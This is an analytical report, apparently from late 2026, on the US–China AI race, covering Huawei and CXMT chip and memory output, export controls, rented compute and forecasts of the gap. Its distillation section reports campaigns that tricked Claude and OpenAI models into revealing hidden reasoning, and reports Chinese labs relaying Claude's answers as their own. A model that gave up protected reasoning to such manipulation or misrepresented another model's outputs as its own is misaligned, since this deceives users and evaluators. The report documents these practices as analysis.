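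In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire suspects that the slower chip shows how much Huawei had depended on TSMC. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the finished chips would have the computing power of about a million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. Patel and colleagues thought this stock would run out by mid-2026, but they expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then.

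Other Chinese designers want SMIC's wafers too. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* says SMIC would have to take some of the capacity for them from other important customers, such as Huawei. Additional Cambricon chips might therefore add little to the national total, especially if they also use HBM that Huawei would have bought.

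### CXMT and the memory stockpile

China stockpiled as much HBM as it could before the American controls took effect. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million foreign stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Samsung sent 7 million of those in the month between the announcement of the controls in December 2024 and their start. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026.

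CXMT has been slow to replace this supply. In *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, Tom's Hardware had "little doubt" that CXMT and its Chinese rivals could make HBM3, an older type of HBM, in volume in 2026 or 2027. Mujtaba later reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3 had been delayed to the second half of 2026.

*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, October 28, 2026) cites two people familiar with CXMT's plans who said that only 20% to 30% of its newer HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4.

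Four weeks later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with Huawei-branded HBM but had not disclosed who made it. If the HBM is Chinese, production may be further along than outsiders think, but if it comes from a stockpile of foreign HBM, Huawei could struggle to keep making the chips.

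Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised prices by 20% to 50%. Huawei's 910C, a chip from 2025, went from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 in less than a year, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. Part of the increase may reflect the cost of memory, which has risen for everyone. Nvidia is considering using less memory in a future chip.

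Epoch AI expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold. But Nvidia's chips will also do much more computing for each gigabyte of memory. That advantage grows from 2.7-fold to about ninefold, so the total gap only halves:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

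If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its computing power would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Its total memory bandwidth (how fast all its chips together can move data) would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can generate answers, so Huawei may be somewhat better placed to run models than to train them.

### Forecasts and results

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Patel and colleagues called that number far too low and forecast 805,000 from Huawei alone. The market researcher IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025, out of 1.65 million from all Chinese vendors, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

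The Commerce Department was off by at least a factor of four if it meant all finished chips. It may have meant only chips that China could make without foreign parts, in which case the IDC figures don't show whether it was right. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

McGuire's median scenario had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025. The aggressive scenario had it making 800,000, which McGuire called twice the highest public estimate. The aggressive figure was almost exactly right.

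The main forecasts use different units and cover different groups of companies. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, for example, counts high-end data-centre chips from every Chinese vendor.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | not given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | not given |
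| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026, with CXMT's HBM alone | not given |
| McGuire, median | December 2025 | 1 million Huawei chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | under 3%, then 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive | December 2025 | 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4%, then 2% |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | 2.12 million Chinese high-end chips in 2026 | not given |
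| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 | under 4% |

Patel and colleagues seem to have been far too pessimistic about 2026. But they were forecasting what Huawei could make with CXMT's memory, and their range is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 for Chinese HBM. They were wrong about how Huawei would respond. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei then designed the 950PR around it. This chip is for processing a user's prompt, which needs a lot of computing but less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. It accounts for half of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

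Huawei's plans changed too. In 2025 it intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That is enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Under Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei misses the 910C target but makes nearly twice as many chips overall.

DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to have about 13% of the global market in 2026. This is much higher than the 4% figure, mostly because DIGITIMES counts a Huawei chip and a far more powerful Nvidia chip as one unit each. Its forecast of 136% growth implies a total of only 900,000 Chinese chips in 2025. IDC's total for that year was nearly twice as high, presumably because it included weaker chips.

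Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, says that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match McGuire's aggressive scenario, so they were a high estimate for Huawei as of December 2025. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, could have made the American lead look larger by citing the median scenario. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is also close to 4%, because Huawei has obtained more memory than the median scenario assumed.

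The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives lower figures. Feith cited its estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% of the American level. In a separate national estimate, IFP calculated that the United States would get 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, which puts China at about 3% of the American level. National comparisons add Cambricon and other Chinese companies, but they also add Google's and Amazon's own chips to the American total, so they don't necessarily raise China's percentage.

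Investment banks mostly forecast market shares. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 86% of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* that Bernstein expects Huawei to hold about half of the Chinese market and Nvidia 8%. Both forecasts could be right even if China falls further behind in computing power. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, Chinese companies would have nearly the whole market, however few chips they made.

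The latest news could raise the forecasts for 2027. *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Huawei said on September 17 it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 960DT, the training version, is arriving three quarters early, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 950s in 2027. If they were all 960s with twice the performance, the aggressive forecast would rise from 2% to 4%. That is unlikely because factories need time to switch and Huawei, as it acknowledged in September, cannot keep up with demand.

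### Short and long timelines

China has never relied only on its own chips. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards there in 2025, more than all Chinese vendors combined, which helps explain how Chinese models stayed within months of American ones. Jensen Huang has since said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Legal imports, smuggling and rented foreign computers could still add a great deal of computing power, but if China gets less from these sources, its chances of reaching AGI first will depend more on Huawei and CXMT.

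If AGI arrives by 2028, China's chances of reaching it first look poor. Huawei's annual output would be between 1% and 4% of Nvidia's while developers are building it, and no new factory could change that in time. A Chinese developer could still be first if it found a method that needs far less computing, or if the American companies slowed down or pursued the wrong approach.

China could improve its odds by putting all its chips into one project while American companies divide theirs. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with McGuire, supports the basic idea: a developer can combine many weaker chips, up to a point, and what counts is their total computing power. Suppose the American project that reaches AGI uses 5% of one year's Nvidia output, the same share as in the 2024 forum comment about a Chinese catch-up. A Chinese project with a full year of Huawei's output would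 then compare as follows:

| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Basis | Size relative to the American project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Chinese HBM only, 2028 | one-fifth |
| 4% | all sources of memory, 2026 | four-fifths |
| 15% | optimistic scenario for 2030 | three times |

The commenter assumed a 10% share, which domestic production alone probably won't reach before 2030. The result also depends heavily on the 5% figure. If one American company used 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times as many as Huawei will make for all its customers.

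A single Chinese project could still be very large in absolute terms. Huawei's 2026 output has about three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire described as the largest AI data centre operating in late 2025. But more than 40% of that output comes from 950PRs, which Huawei designed for reading prompts rather than training. The rest would need fast connections and good software to work as one system. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in a single system, but data moving between distant chips would have to share slower connections.

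Concentrating chips in a national project would also require taking them from teams like Lin Junyang's at Alibaba, which already needed most of its compute for deliveries. That would leave fewer Chinese teams trying different methods. This might be worthwhile if developers already knew how to build AGI and only needed a bigger training run. But if they still had to discover how, having fewer teams could lower China's chance of finding the answer first.

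If AGI takes longer to arrive, China could be making far more AI chips by then. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei then produces 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with about 1 million in 2028. That is more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation is rough because it relies on a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications, and some analysts expect 1.4 million memory wafers a month instead of 2 million.

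If AGI arrives in November 2030, Metaculus's median date, China won't get much use out of this growth, because most of the new chips will have only just left the factory. If it arrives in 2035, China would have time to install them, and perhaps to get Chinese EUV machines and stacked processors working at scale. By 2050, the median year among LEAP's experts assuming AGI is ever built, a memory shortage in 2026 would be almost no help in predicting which country had more computing power.

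## How have export controls changed the expected lead?

Export controls have probably lengthened the American lead, but nobody has published a careful estimate of how many months they have added. Analysts have estimated the controls' effect on computing power, and people inside Chinese companies have told reporters how long their next models may be delayed. A projection that Chinese models could fall "up to nine months" behind spread in November 2026, but it appears to come from an estimate about distillation rather than chips.

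### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists strangling China's AI industry as the controls' first aim. It argues that Washington couldn't target only the Chinese military, because Beijing makes sure that the military can always use the best commercial AI.

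BIS had identified powerful chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips with adjustable speeds. BIS had also underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. In October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange test, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

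The next revision, in December 2024, added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. It also extended US rules to more foreign-made products, as the law firm Covington describes in *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries, and put controls on the parameters of closed AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

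US policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications.

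Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived there or in Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). But Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

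By autumn, Beijing was the main obstacle to Nvidia's chip sales in China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips that quarter, the price would have been $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sales or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

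### What is in force in December 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. Export law covered the transfer of a chip but did not clearly cover its use over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the House of Representatives passed the act on January 12, 2026, to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power to control such remote use. The Senate had not passed the bill by May.

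The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, tackles the same problem by licensing the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing that much. (The rule calls them "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use. It has nothing to do with a test for AGI.)

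"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score on this measure is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800:

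12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is a low limit for a company that wants to train a leading model. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s legally in 2026. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. The rule seems to allow smaller rentals in unconnected data centres, but those chips could not easily train one large model together.

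The main restrictions on December 5, 2026, were:

| What a Chinese company wants | Rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| H200s for use in China | licence, with case-by-case review | January 2026 |
| More powerful AI chips for use in China | licence, which BIS normally refuses | October 2022 |
| Advanced AI chips for a foreign subsidiary | licence | November 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory | licence | December 2024 |
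| More than about 760 H100s' worth of rented compute abroad | the supplier needs a licence | November 2026 |

Conditions published in the Federal Register cap a chip's shipments to China at half the volume that its maker ships to American users. Buyers must also check that nobody on a prohibited list uses the chips remotely.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Suppliers don't need a licence to sell to American-owned companies there if they report the sales. The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

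Some of this could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance reminding exporters about the 2023 rule on foreign subsidiaries, but did not tell legitimate data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

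### From fewer chips to later models

AI developers divide their compute among serving customers, running experiments and training new models. When chips are short, they have to cut experiments and training the most, because paying customers expect the service to keep working.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers, 20,000 for experiments and 20,000 for training. If it loses 30,000 chips and keeps its service unchanged, it has only 10,000 left for experiments and training instead of 40,000. A 30% cut in total compute becomes a 75% cut in the compute it uses to build better models. Lin Junyang described a similar problem at Alibaba in January.

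Smaller training runs usually produce weaker models. Running fewer experiments may do more damage over time, because developers find better training methods by trying many ideas and keeping the few that work. Anthropic argues that better algorithms can't make up for a lack of compute, since discovering them takes compute too. As AI models do more of the research, a company with fewer chips will also be able to run fewer models to do it. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's own data, and Chinese developers have made similar complaints about compute.

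Some companies have had to limit their services and research. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028.

Export controls take time to affect the expected lead because China can keep using the chips it already has. Companies can also stockpile before a rule starts, as they did with foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Training and testing a model takes months, so Chinese models released before the end of 2026 will mostly reflect the compute that Chinese companies had before the November rule.

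China's disadvantage then grows as the technology improves. If China's stock of chips stayed the same while America's doubled every year, an American advantage of 5 to 1 would become 20 to 1 in two years. A small gap between the countries' models soon after a new rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule will work.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have found ways around the controls from the start. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, rented Nvidia chips through third parties, and that SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, was accused of buying banned components through intermediaries.

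Smuggling has since reached a large scale. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the servers cost $40,000 per AI chip, they would contain about 60,000 chips. In H100-equivalents, that would be at least 7% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

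For Chinese companies, renting restricted chips overseas has been easier than smuggling them, and mostly legal. A company can rent thousands of chips under one contract without having to get them past customs. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware.

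Early signs suggest that the November rule is reducing these rentals. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 about a month later. This 7% drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, although rental prices also fall for other reasons.

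Rented compute makes it hard to say how much the controls had achieved before November. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, which includes smuggled compute, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. Benchmarks measure both parts together, so a six-month gap today could hide a much larger gap in what China could do without American technology.

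### How much compute, and how many months?

Anthropic cites a study, which it doesn't name, estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if Washington tightened its restrictions. The Institute for Progress estimates 31 times as much if no American chips reach China, but it counts only the computing power that each country adds in 2026. The two figures may be consistent, because the study's ratio would be lower if it counted all the chips in use, including those China has already bought.

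The H200s in Hong Kong show how much chip sales could matter. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a ratio of about 26 to one. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing speed, so it counts here as one H100-equivalent. If 600,000 of those H200s had gone to Chinese companies, China would have had 1.48 million H100-equivalents from these two suppliers and everyone else would have had 22.4 million from Nvidia, a ratio of 15 to one.

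No accepted formula turns such ratios into months, but a simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the leading developers use five times as much compute each year, and that a country with a given fraction of America's compute can build only what American companies could build when they had that amount. The gap in months is then:

12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(5)

This formula gives a gap of 12 months at Asialink's current ratio of about five to one and 18 months at 11 to one, so tighter controls would add about six months. Most measured gaps are shorter, at four to eight months, which suggests that China makes up for some of its disadvantage by other means. Distillation is probably one of them, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that it could undercut the chip controls.

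The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, gives a more direct estimate. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That is a worst case, because BIS can still grant licences and the rule permits small rentals.

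Doubling the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to 12 would add three months to its average gap with the American frontier, provided that its new models were still as close to the frontier when they came out. For example, if each model were five months behind at release, the gap would grow to 11 months before the next release on a six-month schedule, for an average of eight, and to 17 months on a 12-month schedule, for an average of 11. The gap for China as a whole would grow less if other companies released strong models in between, but many of them also depend on rented chips.

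The same report says Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Better American safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay. The loss of rented compute could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, so chips may explain further delay but not the delay so far.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited a lag of "up to nine months" in a November 27 headline that named export controls first among the pressures on Chinese developers. The figure almost certainly comes from an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, which The News International had reported a day earlier. They estimated that their lag behind the best American models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

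DeepSeek's researchers made that estimate in October, before the rule on overseas data centres existed. It therefore implies distillation is worth three to six months to DeepSeek, and can't be used to measure the effect of chip controls. A nine-month lag would also be close to an earlier estimate, since CAISI had already put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Anthropic's larger figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, depends on Washington stopping most smuggling, offshore rentals and distillation, and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible", so the figure is more a policy goal than a forecast.

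No forecasting crowd or expert panel appears to have revised its forecast of the race and cited a new export rule as the reason. The closest example is Moonshot's revised schedule, which covers only one company's releases. In June, Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Claude Fable 5 by March 2027. That forecast could provide a test of the rule's effect, but existing rentals can continue until mid-February, so the rule may come too late to affect the outcome much.

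### Do the controls help China become self-sufficient?

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chips and to use fewer of them. Jensen Huang made the commercial argument in April 2026, saying that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, their money goes to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips and software.

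Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of September 2023 is better evidence that the export controls on equipment had gaps than that they made the Chinese chipmaker SMIC work faster. The phone contained a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, although the controls were meant to keep China from making chips more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometres. A new chipmaking process takes years to develop, so SMIC had probably started this one before the October 2022 rules.

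Anthropic also points out that Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency years before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national fund for the chip industry. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's own efforts.

Beijing doesn't seem to share that executive's confidence. Reuters reports that when Washington allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. It presumably thought that Nvidia's chips would take customers from Chinese suppliers. That supports Huang's view of the market, but it also suggests that looser American rules would not end China's push for self-sufficiency, because Beijing can protect Huawei by restricting imports itself.

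Software may offer better evidence for the objection. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, scarcity has pushed the company towards a model that needs much less hardware. But American developers can use the same kind of idea on far more chips, especially when Chinese companies publish their methods.

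A rough calculation can test the objection for hardware. Even if half of Huawei's 2026 output, or 440,000 H100-equivalents, exists only because of the controls, China would still be worse off this year if the controls had kept out American chips with more computing power than that. The stock in Hong Kong alone was larger, and Chinese companies would presumably buy more, and newer, chips in an open market.

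That balance could change over time, since a factory built in 2026 can keep producing for many years. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 rules as a bet that "time and innovation" were on America's side while China tried to replace American technology. The bet looks good if AGI arrives by 2030, but if it comes much later, China could have an independent chip industry that the controls helped create.

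## Can China stay just behind the frontier, and could it overtake?

Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier by months for most of the past three years, despite having far less compute. The fast-follower thesis is that they will stay close behind. A testable version is that the backward-looking gap, averaged over each year, stays between zero and 12 months until AGI arrives. Averaging matters because the gap reached 14 months in 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. If the thesis is right, the United States will reach AGI first and China will probably follow within about a year.

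The forum post *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a podcaster with roughly this view, who described "quiet confidence" in China that the country would stay close in the race for AGI, although it "may not fully catch up". In June, Sentinel forecast a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Claude Fable 5 within about nine months, which also fits this view.

Some people expect China to fall further behind. In 2024 the essayist Gwern sketched what he called an "extreme bear case" on Chinese AI, to counter the common claim that China was six months behind and about to overtake the West. He suspected that advanced chips were cheap on Chinese wholesale markets mainly because few people wanted them, so lifting the export controls would change little. That suspicion now looks wrong, because Huawei can't keep up with demand for its chips. Anthropic's scenario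 of a 12-to-24-month American lead also contradicts the view that China will stay just behind, but it depends on Washington adopting the policies Anthropic wants.

Others expect China to take the lead. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chance of the top AI company being Chinese within three to five years was "quite high", and State of AI predicts that a Chinese model will top a major leaderboard. It leaves open whether the model could stay there long enough to change how the market sees Chinese AI. A model could lead a leaderboard and still trail on harder tests.

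### How a follower keeps up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A follower can partly make up for this gap because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

Suppose ten research ideas look equally promising, only one works, and testing each takes one large experiment. The leader needs 5.5 experiments on average to find the one that works. A follower who already knows which one it is needs a single experiment, so it could keep up with less than a fifth of the leader's experimental compute. In practice, a product launch usually shows that something is possible but not exactly how to do it. A follower also can't start until the leader has finished, so this saving can't put it ahead.

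Published methods fill in some of the missing details and help both countries. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Companies with little compute also have a strong reason to find methods that use less of it. Epoch AI cites the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

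Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Yao moved from OpenAI to Tencent, for example. It is hard to say how many months such a move saves the new employer.

Chinese developers also use American models as research assistants. Alibaba used Claude to help build the practice environments in which its own models learn and to work on new model designs, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. In these cases Claude sped up the engineers' work as well as supplying training data. Such assistance may be harder to stop than distillation, because a request to fix training software can look like ordinary programming.

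### Evidence of distillation

The best evidence from the Chinese side is a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

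A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team reuse the result of one expensive query. Once an American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese team can use the answer in as many training runs as it likes. Government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction to distil American models.

These documents are hard to dismiss as American propaganda. But the projects Reuters describes mostly trained small models from teacher models that are now old, so they provide little evidence of how much American models contributed to a flagship such as Kimi K3. The evidence about flagships comes mainly from the American companies.

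Much of their evidence concerns hidden reasoning. Leading models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and the full reasoning is better training material than the answer alone. Anthropic therefore gives users a coded reference to Claude's raw reasoning instead of the text. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another campaign first tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick, and then scaled up the tricks that worked.

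Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. These resellers open thousands of accounts with invented identities, stolen credit cards and stolen login keys, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic published counts for five of the seven developers:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
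|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of the 190 million exchanges became training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. If that happened during an outside evaluation, it would inflate the Chinese model's score, though evaluators can avoid this by running the model on their own computers if its weights are open.

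Anthropic's counts of distillation exchanges have grown quickly. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

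OpenAI found a similar campaign, which began in early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated its models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption. OpenAI linked a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

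The US government has largely adopted the companies' account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese developers and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. Chinese officials answered similar complaints in July by defending distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. It is standard, and American companies routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

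It seems well established that large-scale distillation took place, because the Chinese papers and the American disclosures both describe the basic practice. The exact counts are less certain because they come from competitors of the accused companies, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls.

### How much of China's capability comes from the United States?

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic said in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on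 American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats the American contribution as the main one.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that benchmarks can't settle this. Its chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The three US agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024, so the lead grew while Chinese companies were distilling. Without distillation, it might have grown faster.

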